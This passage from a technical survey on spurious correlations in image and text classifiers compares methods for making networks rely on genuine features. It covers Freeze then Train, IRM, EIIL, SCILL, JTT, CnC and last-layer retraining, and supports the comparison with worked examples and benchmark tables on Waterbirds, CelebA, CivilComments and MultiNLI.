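Perfect correlation is therefore not enough to make a network ignore the genuine feature. The last figure varied by about 20 points between runs. Blacking out is still an imperfect test, so the scores near 50% don't prove that the representation lacked information about the clothes or characters.

The claim that only easier spurious features do damage is too general, because this experiment tests only features that are always right. In the example with 95% and 90% reliability, neither feature is easier, and the predictor still follows the spurious one. When two features are equally reliable, the network relies on the easier one. Shah and colleagues showed that it can sometimes do so even when the easier feature is less reliable.

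Murali and colleagues also propose prediction depth as an early warning of reliance on spurious features. They trained a 121-layer DenseNet to detect pneumothorax in chest X-rays. After one pass through the data, the images' prediction depths already had peaks at 4 and 40, which barely changed for the rest of training. Heatmaps showed that the early layers responded to chest drains and other irrelevant marks. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.74 for those without. On pneumonia and Covid-19 datasets whose healthy and sick images came from different sources, a high peak appeared in the first layers by the second pass.

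Such a peak shows that many images are easy for the network, but an easy genuine feature would also produce one. Murali and colleagues consider these peaks suspicious because radiologists find the tasks hard, and then inspect the heatmaps. The method works without group labels, but someone must know how hard the task should be and which parts of the image matter.

### Noise in the genuine feature

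So far, the hardest genuine features have mostly been perfectly reliable. In practice labels contain mistakes, and some images are ambiguous. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, show that this can make standard training lose a feature that a new last layer would need. Their theory uses the following data:

y = (genuine inputs)·β + core noise

spurious inputs = y·γ + spurious noise

Here β and γ are fixed vectors of length one. At test time, the spurious inputs contain only noise. If the core noise has standard deviation η_core and the spurious noise η_spu, the predictor with the lowest training loss gives the genuine feature this share of the weight:

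α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

The share is 0.8 if the core noise is half as large as the spurious noise, and 0.2 if it is twice as large. The network has two linear layers and learns a compressed representation that can mix the two features. A new last layer then has to scale the mixture up to recover the label. With a share of 0.2, it would have to multiply the mixture by five, which would also amplify the spurious noise.

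Ye and colleagues prove that if the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the test error after last-layer retraining approaches at most 1 + η_core²/η_spu² times the best possible error, or 1.25 times when the core noise is half as large. If the core noise is larger, they prove a lower bound instead, which can reach three times the best possible error when the core noise is twice as large. These results assume squared loss, unlimited data and very long training. Retraining could still fix the predictor in the two-feature example, where the genuine feature was also the noisier one, because the example supplied the features as separate entries.

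To test the theory, they started from networks pretrained on ImageNet and flipped some labels in both the training data and the data used to refit the last layer, but kept the test labels clean. They then compared networks trained on the task with the original ImageNet networks, refitting the last layer in both cases. On Waterbirds, where the background is wrong for 5% of training images, training on the task raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points with no flipped labels, but already lowered it with 6% flipped, and lowered it by 5.5 points with 10% flipped. On Dominoes, the effect ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12.

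CelebA fits the theory less well. Ye and colleagues removed some images so that gender predicted the wrong label for about 6% of the rest. Training helped by 2.5 points with no labels flipped, and still helped by 0.5 points with 10% flipped. More label noise made the representation worse, as predicted, but training did not become harmful when that noise exceeded the noise in the spurious feature.

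Their remedy, Freeze then Train, keeps some features that the labels cannot influence.

1. Take a pretrained network and compute its representation of each training image.
2. Apply principal component analysis to these representations, without using the labels, and freeze the resulting features. By default they make up a quarter of the final representation.
3. Train a second copy of the network on the labels to supply the remaining features, together with a last layer that uses both sets.
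4. Refit the last layer on held-out data, balanced by the spurious feature.

On Waterbirds with 10% of the labels flipped, the method reached 92.4% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 87.6% for standard training followed by the same refitting. With clean labels it was slightly worse, at 94.5% against 95.0%. These groups depend only on the background, so the scores are not comparable with the DFR results above. Averaged over all noise levels, the method gained 1.7 points on Waterbirds, 0.3 on CelebA and 4.1 on Dominoes. Without added noise, it also beat standard training by 2.3 to 2.8 points on three collections of images in different styles.

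Much of Freeze then Train's gain on Waterbirds comes from preserving what the network learned about birds from ImageNet. The principal components alone, with no further training, averaged 92.9% on the worst group, close to Freeze then Train's 93.1%. At 10% noise they scored 93.1%, more than Freeze then Train with its default settings. The method can therefore protect a genuine feature learned in pretraining, but not one that the network has yet to learn.

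### Why networks can both learn and ignore the genuine feature

Some of the disagreement arises because some studies test whether a feature can be decoded from the network's representation, while others test whether the network relies on it. But Hermann and Lampinen found a hard feature that was missing from the representation, not just unused, so the experimental conditions also matter.

| Study and task | How often the easy feature is right | Genuine feature | Start and training | What happens to the genuine feature |
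|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pezeshki and colleagues, points in a plane | always | needs a curved boundary | random weights; longer training makes no difference | output ignores it |
| Shah and colleagues, slabs | 95% | always right, six linear pieces | random weights; at least 98% training accuracy | output ignores it |
| Hermann and Lampinen, binary strings | 80% or more | 90% right, exclusive-or | random weights; 256 examples | output mostly ignores it, and it is hard to decode |
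| Qiu and colleagues, parities | up to 99% | always right, more positions | random weights; fresh examples until learned | network learns it late |
| Murali and colleagues, Dominoes | always | always right, easier or harder | at least 98.9% validation accuracy | output uses it if it is easier |
| Ye and colleagues, Waterbirds | 95% | wrong label in 0% to 10% of images | ImageNet pretraining | training makes it less decodable from 6% noise |

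The number of exceptions seems to matter more than their share. Qiu and colleagues' network learned the genuine feature with 1% exceptions, while Hermann and Lampinen's failed to represent it with 20%. With fresh data, new exceptions keep appearing and the network can't memorise them, so the remaining gradient, however small, always points toward the genuine feature. A network trained on 256 examples can memorise the exceptions before it finds a difficult feature that explains them. The two tasks also differ in other ways, but Qiu and colleagues' lower scores with fixed training sets support this explanation.

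It also fits the results of Kirichenko and colleagues, whose networks needed pretraining to represent the birds in Waterbirds but not to represent hair colour in CelebA. The genuine feature is harder to learn in Waterbirds, which also has only 240 exceptions, compared with 1,387 blond men in CelebA. A pretrained network already represents birds when training on the task begins, so the exceptions are needed only to preserve that feature and give it weight. Without pretraining, the network also has to learn from those few exceptions how to tell one kind of bird from another.

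## Can inputs and labels alone reveal which feature is genuine?

Even if a network represents both the bird and the background, a method needs information about which of them the last layer should use. DFR and group DRO get this information from group labels, and SpuFix gets it from a person's judgements about features. Other proposals try to use only the inputs and their class labels. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that this can't succeed in general, because inputs and labels don't determine which feature is genuine.

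### Two explanations for the same data

Their example has two binary features, which one can think of as the shape and the colour of a handwritten digit. Each label makes up half of the data. Shape matches the label in 75% of examples and colour in 85%, and given the label, the two go wrong independently. Multiplying gives the share of each kind of example:

both match: 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375

only shape matches: 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125

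only colour matches: 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125

neither matches: 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375

Two different processes generate exactly these data.

- **Shape is genuine.** A coin flip decides the shape, and the label copies it with probability 0.75. The colour then copies the label, with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in another. Half the data come from each environment, so the average is 0.85.
- **Colour is genuine.** A coin flip decides the colour, and the label copies it with probability 0.85. The shape then copies the label, with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other, which averages 0.75.

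The share of examples where both features match the label is 0.75 × 0.85 under one process and 0.85 × 0.75 under the other, and the other three shares are also equal. An algorithm that sees only the pooled data must therefore treat the two processes alike.

Suppose the spurious feature matches the label in only 10% of test examples. Predicting from shape then gives 75% accuracy if shape is genuine and 10% if colour is. Predicting from colour gives 10% if shape is genuine and 85% if colour is. Even a randomised rule designed for this test couldn't guarantee more than about 55% accuracy regardless of which feature is genuine.

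Lin and colleagues extend this to other data in their Theorem 1. They define genuine features, X_v, as the direct causes of the label Y. They assume that Y is a function of X_v and independent noise, and that the input preserves both X_v and the spurious features X_s. They also require P(X_s, Y) ≠ 0, meaning that the spurious features and the label occur together with non-zero probability. They prove that any such pooled distribution can also be generated by another process with different genuine features, including at least one that is spurious in the original process.

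If there is one genuine feature, the proof amounts to writing the distribution in a different order:

P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_s) · P(Y | X_s) · P(X_v | Y, X_s)

The right-hand side describes a process that first draws the spurious features X_s, then a label that depends on them, and then the originally genuine feature conditional on both. The resulting data have the same joint distribution as the original data, but now X_s causes the label. If there are several genuine features, the proof reclassifies one of them as spurious.

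More data or a larger network can't overcome this limit. But the theorem allows any causal process, however odd, and knowledge from outside the data can rule some of them out. Someone who knows that a feeder doesn't make a bird a hummingbird would reject the swapped recipe immediately, and an algorithm could reject it too if its designer excluded such processes in advance.

A similar problem arises for graph data, where one part of each graph is genuine and another is spurious. In an example from *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023), pooling two environments makes both parts equally predictive, so swapping their roles would leave the pooled data unchanged. MoleOOD and GIL, two methods that try to infer the environments, failed to recover the environments and did worse than standard training.

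### What environment labels add

The two processes do differ within each environment. If shape is genuine, it is 75% reliable in both environments while the reliability of colour changes. If colour is genuine, the reliability of shape changes instead. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use such differences. Their method, IRM, looks for a representation φ for which a single last layer w is optimal in every environment. With R_e for the average loss in environment e, it solves

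minimise over φ and w: sum over e of R_e(w, φ)

subject to: in every environment e, no other last layer has a lower loss on φ than w

Suppose shape is the genuine feature. If φ contains only shape, the best last layer predicts with 75% confidence in both environments, so the same layer is optimal in both. If φ contains only colour, the best confidence is 80% in one environment and 90% in the other, so no single layer is optimal in both. A representation that ignores the input also satisfies the constraint, because guessing is then optimal in every environment. IRM also minimises the loss to avoid such representations.

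Checking every possible last layer is impractical, so the usual version, IRMv1, lets φ output the logit directly and asks only whether rescaling it would help:

minimise over φ: sum over e of [R_e(φ) + λ · |slope of R_e(w·φ) at w = 1|]

A predictor that follows colour with 85% confidence is well calibrated on the pooled data. But the slope of its loss is −0.087 in the environment where colour is 90% reliable, because more confidence would lower the loss there, and +0.087 in the environment where colour is 80% reliable. The two slopes cancel in the pooled data, but both add to the penalty. A predictor that follows shape with 75% confidence has a slope of zero in both environments.

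Environment labels make it possible to identify the genuine feature, but IRM may still miss it. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), IRM's main guarantee covers linear models with sufficiently diverse environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the practical version of IRM can miss natural invariances even on very simple problems, and can then generalise worse than standard training.

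### Inferring environments from a network's mistakes

When nobody has recorded the environments, one can try to construct them. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL; Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) does this in three steps.

1. Train a reference network, normally with standard training, and freeze it.
2. Give every training example a probability of belonging to each of two environments. Adjust these probabilities to make the IRM penalty of the reference network as large as possible.
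3. Train a new network on the inferred environments with IRM or group DRO.

If the reference network relies only on the spurious feature, the split that most violates invariance puts the examples where that feature matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. On coloured digits, colour is always right in one environment and always wrong in the other, while shape is 75% reliable in both, so IRM drops colour. Creager and colleagues got 68.4% test accuracy with these environments and 65.5% with the dataset's own, where the reliability of colour differs by only ten percentage points.

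EIIL also raised worst-group accuracy on harder data, from 60.3% to 78.7% on Waterbirds and from 61.6% to 67.0% on CivilComments. Group DRO with the true groups reached 84.6% on Waterbirds and 69.8% on CivilComments. For CivilComments, Creager and colleagues tuned every method on worst-group validation accuracy, so EIIL's result there depends on group labels at the third of the five levels of human information.

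### Swapping shape and colour

Lin and colleagues tested such methods on two tasks in which the genuine and spurious features trade places. The label follows the digit's shape in the usual task and its colour in the swapped task, and the other feature is spurious. The pooled training data have the same statistics in both tasks, as in the binary example. In each task, the spurious feature matches the label in 10% of test images.

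| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, usual task | Test accuracy, swapped task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Learning from Failure | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Standard training on the genuine feature alone | not needed | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Only IRM does well on both tasks. EIIL uses a reference network that follows colour in both, so its environments lead IRM to reject colour in both. EIIL therefore succeeds on the usual task but fails on the swapped one. Learning from Failure, which gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased network gets wrong, fails on the usual task instead.

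Training accuracy does not reveal which feature is genuine, because it is similar on the usual task and the swapped one. EIIL scored 72.5% on the usual task's training images and 74.0% on the swapped task's, while standard training scored 86.4% and 86.3%. Accuracy on a validation set from the same source would not reveal it either.

The failure also occurs without an artificial swap. Creager and colleagues kept shape as the genuine feature and varied its reliability by changing the share of wrong labels. With more than 20% wrong labels, the reference network relied on colour, and EIIL matched or beat IRM. With less than 10%, shape was the better predictor, so standard training relied on shape and did well, but EIIL failed because its reference network relied on the genuine feature. EIIL worked at every noise level when they replaced this network with a predictor written by hand to use only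 colour, but writing that predictor required knowing that colour was spurious, which the labels could not show.

### When inferred groups are enough

Even a reference network that relies on spurious features is not always enough. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) derives two conditions that inferred groups must meet.

One condition, called falsity exposure, is that if some function of the spurious features predicts the label, its relation to the label must differ between groups. Otherwise invariant learning has no basis for rejecting it. Suppose each digit has a spurious colour and a less reliable spurious patch, independent of each other given the label. A reference network that uses both follows colour whenever they conflict, so splitting the data by its mistakes separates images whose colour matches the label from those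 whose colour doesn't. The patch is then equally reliable in both groups, so a network trained by invariant learning on these groups keeps using it.

The other condition, label balance, requires every group to have the same class proportions. On MultiNLI, EIIL produced one group with 2.87 examples of one class for each example of another, and a second group with only 0.17. By Bayes' rule, the odds of one class against the other, given the same value of the genuine feature, would then differ by a factor of 17 across the two groups, so even a predictor that uses only the genuine feature would look unstable.

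Chen and colleagues designed a method, SCILL, to meet both conditions. It sorts examples by the reference network's prediction and keeps splitting them into smaller groups until the prediction no longer indicates the label within any group. It then reweights the examples so that all groups have the same class proportions. Chen and colleagues prove that this removes reliance on the spurious features if the reference network uses only those features and predicts the label from them as well as possible.

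The test of SCILL used digits with a colour and a patch, where a predictor based on shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. With IRM as the final step and settings chosen on ordinary validation data, SCILL reached 62.5%, while EIIL and standard training both reached about 50.6%. Choosing settings on data from the test distribution raised SCILL to 67.5% and EIIL to 63.6%, so much of EIIL's failure was due to how the settings were chosen.

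SCILL also improved accuracy on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which word overlap no longer indicates that one sentence follows from the other. It scored 69.1%, compared with 65.4% for EIIL and 64.9% for standard training. But the reference model for that test used syntactic features designed by hand to capture the bias. The test therefore shows that SCILL uses such knowledge better than EIIL does, but it doesn't show that SCILL would work without that knowledge.

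The theory also assumes that the genuine and spurious features are independent given the label. Photographs can easily break this assumption. A duck's feet are visible on land but not on water, so the bird's visible shape depends on the background even among ducks.

### Using the time or place of each example

Lin and colleagues' own method adds a source of information that is often cheap, such as when or where somebody collected each example. It learns to split the data by this extra variable Z and chooses the split that makes the current representation look least invariant. At the same time, it trains the representation to be invariant across that split. Given some further technical assumptions, they prove that it identifies the genuine features if Z meets two conditions:

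- Once the genuine features are known, Z gives no further information about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some split based on Z changes how that feature relates to the label.

They also prove that the method fails without these conditions. A split that can depend freely on the input and label violates the requirement that Z give no further information. It can put all examples of one class in one environment, which makes every feature look unstable. EIIL allows such splits, so there is no general guarantee that its success on the usual digits task will carry over to other tasks.

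On CelebA, the task was to recognise smiling, with gender as the spurious feature. Lin and colleagues gave the method other attributes, such as "young" and "eyeglasses", but not gender. Accuracy on the worst test environment was 47.6% with one attribute, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. Standard training scored 47.6%, EIIL 50.5% and IRM with gender labels 75.0%. Adding attributes helps because it raises the chance that some split exposes the spurious correlation. However, people have to label these attributes on every image, so this version saves little work compared with labelling gender.

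Location is easier to obtain. In one test, networks learned to recognise land cover from satellite data outside Africa and were then tested on data from Africa. Standard training scored 58.3%, EIIL 64.8%, and the new method 66.1% with latitude and longitude as the extra variable, Z. With climate measurements as Z, the new method scored only 62.5%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to climate itself being informative about land cover, which violates their conditions. Choosing Z therefore requires some knowledge of what causes the label, though a person has to choose only once per dataset.

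### Environments must differ enough

Having environment labels is not sufficient if the spurious correlation is the same everywhere. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, calculate how much the environments need to differ. In their model, the input has d dimensions, of which k are genuine, and the spurious part in environment e is

X_s = μ_e · Y + noise

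where μ_e sets the strength of the spurious correlation. Their diversity measure γ depends on the largest difference between environments in the average value of a spurious feature, among inputs with the same genuine features. If μ_e is the same in every environment, γ is zero and no amount of data identifies the genuine features. Otherwise, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

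k(d − k) / (number of environments × γ²)

Doubling γ cuts the required examples to a quarter, while doubling the number of environments only halves them, so a few very different hospitals are more useful than many similar ones. The formula also applies only if the environments vary in every spurious direction. Zhou and colleagues prove that one condition is sufficient for identification, and meeting it takes at least d − k + 1 environments, or 17 for 16 spurious dimensions. Fewer can be enough if the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

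These rates apply to a linear model with Gaussian data. Zhou and colleagues also assume without proof that the problem is well behaved near the correct solution. The formula is therefore a guide to which factors matter, but not a method for planning data collection for an image classifier.

In synthetic tests, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of genuine features that a method selected correctly from 20% to 100%. The results on real benchmarks are harder to interpret. On Waterbirds, "high diversity" meant removing the spurious correlation that the environments shared. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74% to 86% for IRM. It also rose from 68% to 84% for standard training, which doesn't use environments, so most of the gain probably came from the weaker correlation.

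Zhou and colleagues also prove that recovering the genuine feature can be impractical even when the data contain enough information. They start from a problem in which the label depends on a hidden combination of a few inputs, and assume that no algorithm can find this combination in time polynomial in the size of the problem. They then add a spurious input whose correlation with the label differs between two environments. Exhaustive search can find the genuine combination from a moderate number of examples, but it takes exponential time. Any polynomial-time algorithm that found it would also solve the original problem, contrary to the assumption.

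The hardness result is therefore conditional. Zhou and colleagues motivate its assumption with a well-known problem, finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a random graph, but they don't claim that the assumption follows from that problem. The result also concerns specially constructed worst cases, and they expect many practical problems to be tractable. The difficulty lies in finding the hidden combination, since the spurious input is easy to identify from how its correlation with the label changes between environments. A learner would face the same difficulty without any spurious feature, so the result explains little about why networks prefer feeders to birds.

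### Is the easy feature usually the spurious one?

One reply to Lin and colleagues is that genuine and spurious features aren't symmetric in real data. Colour is easier to learn than shape, and a lake may be easier to recognise than a species of duck. If the spurious feature is usually the easier one to learn, a method can reject whichever feature is easier.

Some evidence supports this. Networks tend to learn easy features first, and Creager and colleagues found that EIIL worked better on Waterbirds when they stopped training the reference network early. They suspect that the network relies more on the background early in training. EIIL's good result on land cover is also consistent with a reference network that had learned mostly spurious features.

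But the easier feature is sometimes the genuine one, as hair colour is in CelebA. In Kirichenko and colleagues' background-naming task, the background was genuine and the bird was spurious. A method that always rejects backgrounds would help on Waterbirds but fail on that task, even though the two tasks use the same kind of images and their labels agree on 95% of them.

The rule may also look more reliable than it is, because researchers mostly test these methods on datasets where standard training is known to fail. That known failure is already evidence that the network's preferred feature is spurious. In the two-feature example, the pooled data lack only information about which feature is spurious.

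The two features can also differ in how reliably they predict the label. In Waterbirds only the background has exceptions, so one could assume that the genuine feature is the one that always matches the label. This assumption suits carefully labelled photographs, but it fails on coloured digits, where wrong labels make shape less reliable than colour. It also fails when the spurious feature has no exceptions in the training data.

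### Assumptions that stand in for annotation

Every method that works without annotation needs some assumption of this kind, whether or not its designers state it. The table lists the main assumptions.

| Assumption | Where it is used | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A network with standard training, or a deliberately biased one, relies mainly on the spurious feature | EIIL, Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure | the genuine feature is easier or more reliable, as with digits that have few wrong labels |
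| The reference network's mistakes expose every spurious feature | EIIL | a weaker spurious feature accompanies a stronger one, as with the patch and the colour |
| Genuine and spurious features are independent given the label | SCILL | the background affects how the object looks |
| Spurious features differ more between clusters of data than genuine ones do | heterogeneous risk minimisation, which alternates between inferring environments and learning invariant features | the genuine feature varies more between clusters |
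| A recorded variable changes the spurious correlation but adds nothing about the label beyond the genuine features | Lin and colleagues' method | the variable is itself informative, as with climate and land cover |
| The same feature, genuine or spurious, has the stronger correlation with the label in every environment | *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* | the order changes between environments |

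The pooled training data can't show which of these assumptions holds, but a few labelled examples from another environment might. In the test environment of the digits example, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time. If the shape and colour of a single labelled image from that environment point to different labels, the feature that matches the image's label has at least a 96% probability of being the genuine one.

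## Can training find and upweight the examples that break a spurious correlation?

Most training sets contain some examples in which the genuine and spurious features indicate different classes. Waterbirds has 240. Group DRO gives such examples more weight, but it requires group labels. Several methods try to find the examples automatically. They train a first model meant to rely on the spurious feature, use the examples it misclassifies as a substitute for the minority groups, and give those examples more influence over a second model. Like EIIL, these methods assume that the first model prefers the spurious feature, and the impossibility result means inputs and labels alone can't confirm this.

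### Errors in place of group labels

In the two-feature example, the standard predictor always follows the spurious feature, so it errs on exactly the 5% of examples where that feature is wrong. Suppose a second predictor trains on data that contain λ copies of each error. The weight on the spurious feature becomes

ln(0.95 / (0.05·λ)) = ln(19/λ)

and the genuine feature keeps its weight of 2.20. At λ = 19 the spurious weight is zero, just as if somebody had balanced the groups by hand. With more copies it turns negative, so a water background counts as evidence against a waterbird. The predictor's decisions follow the genuine feature for any λ between about 2.1 and 171, so a rough choice is good enough here.

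Real error sets are less pure. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how much less. Let the spurious feature match the label in a share ρ of examples, and let the first model's prediction depart from the spurious feature in a share ε. Then

minority share of the errors = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / (ε·ρ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ))

At ρ = 95%, minority examples make up all of the errors when ε is zero, 72% when ε is 2%, half when it is 5%, and 32% when it is 10%. Even 32% is more than six times the minority's share of the data, but when ε is 10%, most of the extra weight goes to ordinary examples.

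The first model also has to make errors. A large network eventually fits every training example, including the exceptions, so no training errors remain to identify them. The methods therefore stop training the first model early, bias it deliberately, or use its errors on data it hasn't seen.

### Four ways to use the first model

Learning from Failure (LfF), which Nam and colleagues published in 2020, trains two networks side by side. The biased network minimises

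(1 − p_B(x)^q) / q

where p_B(x) is the probability that it gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the usual gradient multiplied by p_B(x)^q. Examples that the network already gets right therefore count for more, which strengthens its early preference for easy features. The second network uses the ordinary loss, with each example weighted by

W(x) = L_B(x) / (L_B(x) + L_D(x))

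where L_B and L_D are the ordinary losses (−ln of the probability for the correct label) of the biased and the second network. Suppose the second network is still undecided, at 50%. An example to which the biased network gives 5% gets a weight of 0.81, and one to which it gives 95% gets 0.07.

Just Train Twice (JTT), by Liu and colleagues (2021), replaces the gradual weights with a cut-off.

1. Train a network in the standard way, but stop after a limited number of passes through the data.
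2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a new network to minimise (sum of the losses on the other examples) + λ · (sum of the losses on the errors).

Correct-n-Contrast (CnC), by Zhang and colleagues (2022), uses the first network's predictions to decide which images the second network should represent alike. For each image, the "positives" are images with the same label but a different prediction from the first network, and the "negatives" are images with a different label but the same prediction. If the first network follows the background, the positives for a waterbird on water are mostly waterbirds on land, and the negatives are mostly landbirds on water. The second network minimises its classification loss together with a contrastive loss:

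−ln [ exp(z·z⁺/τ) / (sum over positives of exp(z·z⁺/τ) + sum over negatives of exp(z·z⁻/τ)) ]

Here z is the image's representation scaled to length one, z⁺ and z⁻ are the scaled representations of a positive and a negative example, and τ is a hyperparameter. The loss is low when the representations of waterbirds are close together regardless of background. CnC therefore changes the representation directly, whereas upweighting the misclassified examples changes it only indirectly.

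Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR, 2023), which Izmailov and Wilson helped to develop, changes only the last layer. It trains a network on most of the training data, freezes the representation, and refits the last layer on the remainder with the weights

weight(x) ∝ exp(−γ·p(x)) / (number of examples in the same class)

where p(x) is the first network's probability for the correct label. A penalty keeps the new layer close to the old one. The setting γ does the work of λ in JTT. An example with p = 0.05 gets exp(0.9·γ) times the weight of one from the same class with p = 0.95, so a ratio of 19 needs γ = 3.27.

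### Where the group labels come back in

None of these methods uses group labels to compute its weights, but λ, γ and the stopping point still have to be chosen. In the two-feature example, average accuracy falls by five points once λ is large enough for the predictor to follow the genuine feature. Tuning λ by average accuracy on similar data will therefore select a value that leaves the predictor relying on the spurious feature. Tuning by worst-group accuracy would avoid this, but it requires a validation set with group labels.

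The published results depend heavily on that validation set. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) lists worst-group accuracies on CelebA from earlier papers. JTT scores 81.1% with group-labelled validation data and 40.6% without it, while LfF scores 77.2% with it and 24.4% without. Without the group labels, both methods do worse than standard training, which scores 44.6%.

These figures are second-hand and need some caution. Luo and colleagues report the same average accuracy for each method with and without the labels, 88.0% for JTT and 85.1% for LfF, which would be an odd coincidence for networks whose worst-group accuracy differs so much. In the controlled comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, JTT's average drop over the four test sets was only about half as large.

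Papers also disagree about whether LfF's results needed group labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists LfF's 78.0% on Waterbirds and 77.2% on CelebA among the results that needed no group labels. Luo and colleagues list the same two numbers among those that did. A new method that claims to need no group labels looks weaker or stronger depending on which version of LfF it is compared with.

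Class labels can sometimes replace group labels for tuning an error-based method. BAM, a 2024 method that upweights the errors of a deliberately biased network, can choose its settings by comparing accuracy between classes. Ye and colleagues report that its worst-group accuracy is then 70.8% on MultiNLI, compared with 71.2% when it is tuned with group labels, and 79.3% on CivilComments either way. But comparing classes helps only if the spurious feature hurts one class more than another. In the two-feature example it hurts both equally, and comparing classes would favour the predictor that follows the spurious feature.

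### How much a new last layer gains from class labels alone

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, by LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, is the closest test of whether a network can shift toward genuine features without extra annotation. They started from DFR, removed the group labels, and used half of each validation set as held-out data. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

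| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network on training and held-out data, classes balanced | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| New last layer, no balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| New last layer, classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| New last layer, groups balanced (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Balancing the classes requires no group labels, and LaBonte and colleagues did not tune any settings for it. It does about as well as DFR on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On CelebA, it closes about 70% of the gap between no balancing and DFR. It closes none of the gap on MultiNLI, whose classes are already balanced.

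The Waterbirds score is misleading, however, because each class in the validation set is already split equally between land and water backgrounds. Balancing the classes therefore also balances the groups. The method gets group information from how the images were chosen, even though it never reads a group label.

On CelebA and CivilComments, part of the gain may not come from greater reliance on genuine features. Only 14.9% of the CelebA training images show blond people. If the last layer were a well-calibrated logistic regression, balancing the classes would add ln(0.851/0.149) = 1.74 to the log-odds of "blond" for every image and change nothing else. The model would label more blond men correctly, but gender would influence its output as much as before. On CivilComments, average accuracy falls from 92.0% to 87.1%, which is consistent with the layer simply predicting "toxic" more often.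 Worst-group accuracy can't distinguish such a shift from reduced reliance on the spurious feature.

Practitioners may not have a held-out set, so LaBonte and colleagues also tried setting aside a random 5% of the training data. They balanced the classes at every stage and again did no tuning.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network on all training data | 72.6% | 66.3% | 60.2% | 67.4% |
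| Network on 95%, last layer on the other 5% | 72.4% | 74.1% | 80.7% | 64.4% |
| Last layer refitted on data that the network had already seen | 71.0% | 66.9% | 61.9% | 67.0% |

They call this a "free lunch" because worst-group accuracy rises by 8 points on CelebA and 20 on CivilComments without additional data or labels. On Waterbirds it doesn't change, which is unsurprising because 5% of the training set contains only about twelve images that break the correlation. (Another table in the same paper gives 77.4% for Waterbirds with the best of four ways to split the data, but its CelebA figure for the best split is below the 74.1% here, so the two tables are inconsistent.) On MultiNLI the split lowers it. LaBonte and colleagues suspect that the network there still needs all the available data, because adding the held-out data to ordinary training improved accuracy by almost two points.

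They do not explain why the split works, even though both parts of the data are equally unbalanced. The last row of the table suggests an explanation. As with group DRO, reweighting has little effect on examples that the network already fits closely. On data the network hasn't seen, the rare class still has a high loss, so balancing can change the weights.

LaBonte and colleagues also measured how many minority examples DFR needs. Its balanced CelebA set has 92 images from each of the four groups. They varied the number of blond men by replacing them with blond women, keeping the total constant. Worst-group accuracy was 88.7% with 92 blond men, 78.2% with 23, and still 61.1% with only two or three, compared with 44.1% for standard training. On CivilComments the number hardly mattered, and accuracy stayed between 75.3% and 76.1%. A method that finds even a few dozen of the right examples could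 therefore achieve much of DFR's gain on CelebA.

### Choosing examples by error or disagreement

Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), from the same paper, tries to find those examples. Its best version overall compares two stages of one network.

1. Train a network in the standard way and save a copy after 10%, 20% or 50% of the training.
2. Run the final network and the early copy on the held-out examples, and measure how much their predicted probabilities differ, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
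3. Take the n examples with the largest difference, where n is 20, 100 or 500, and ask a person for their class labels.
4. Adjust the final network's last layer on these examples, starting from its existing weights and balancing the classes.

Other versions measure disagreement with a copy of the network that uses dropout, which switches off random inputs to the last layer, or pick the examples with the highest loss (the worst misclassifications). The versions based on loss need class labels for all held-out examples. LaBonte and colleagues chose n and the other settings using group labels on the other half of the validation set, so SELF is a level 3 method. SELF still performed well with only 1% of those group labels, which is 6 images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA.

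| Selection rule | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Highest loss, final network | 92.6% | 83.0% | 62.7% | 72.2% |
| Highest loss, early copy | 92.2% | 80.4% | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Disagreement, dropout | 92.3% | 85.7% | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Disagreement, early copy | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

Selecting examples by disagreement with the early copy scores within about three points of DFR on every test set. But the results for random examples cast doubt on how much the selection contributes. On CelebA, random examples score 80.2%, compared with 73.7% for a new last layer fitted to the whole held-out set. Selecting by disagreement adds less than four points to that 80.2%, and the random version varied by more than six points between runs. Most of the improvement over fitting to the whole held-out set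 must therefore come from the gentler adjustment of the last layer, or from settings chosen with group labels. Selection clearly helps only on MultiNLI, by six to eight points in three of the four versions that select examples.

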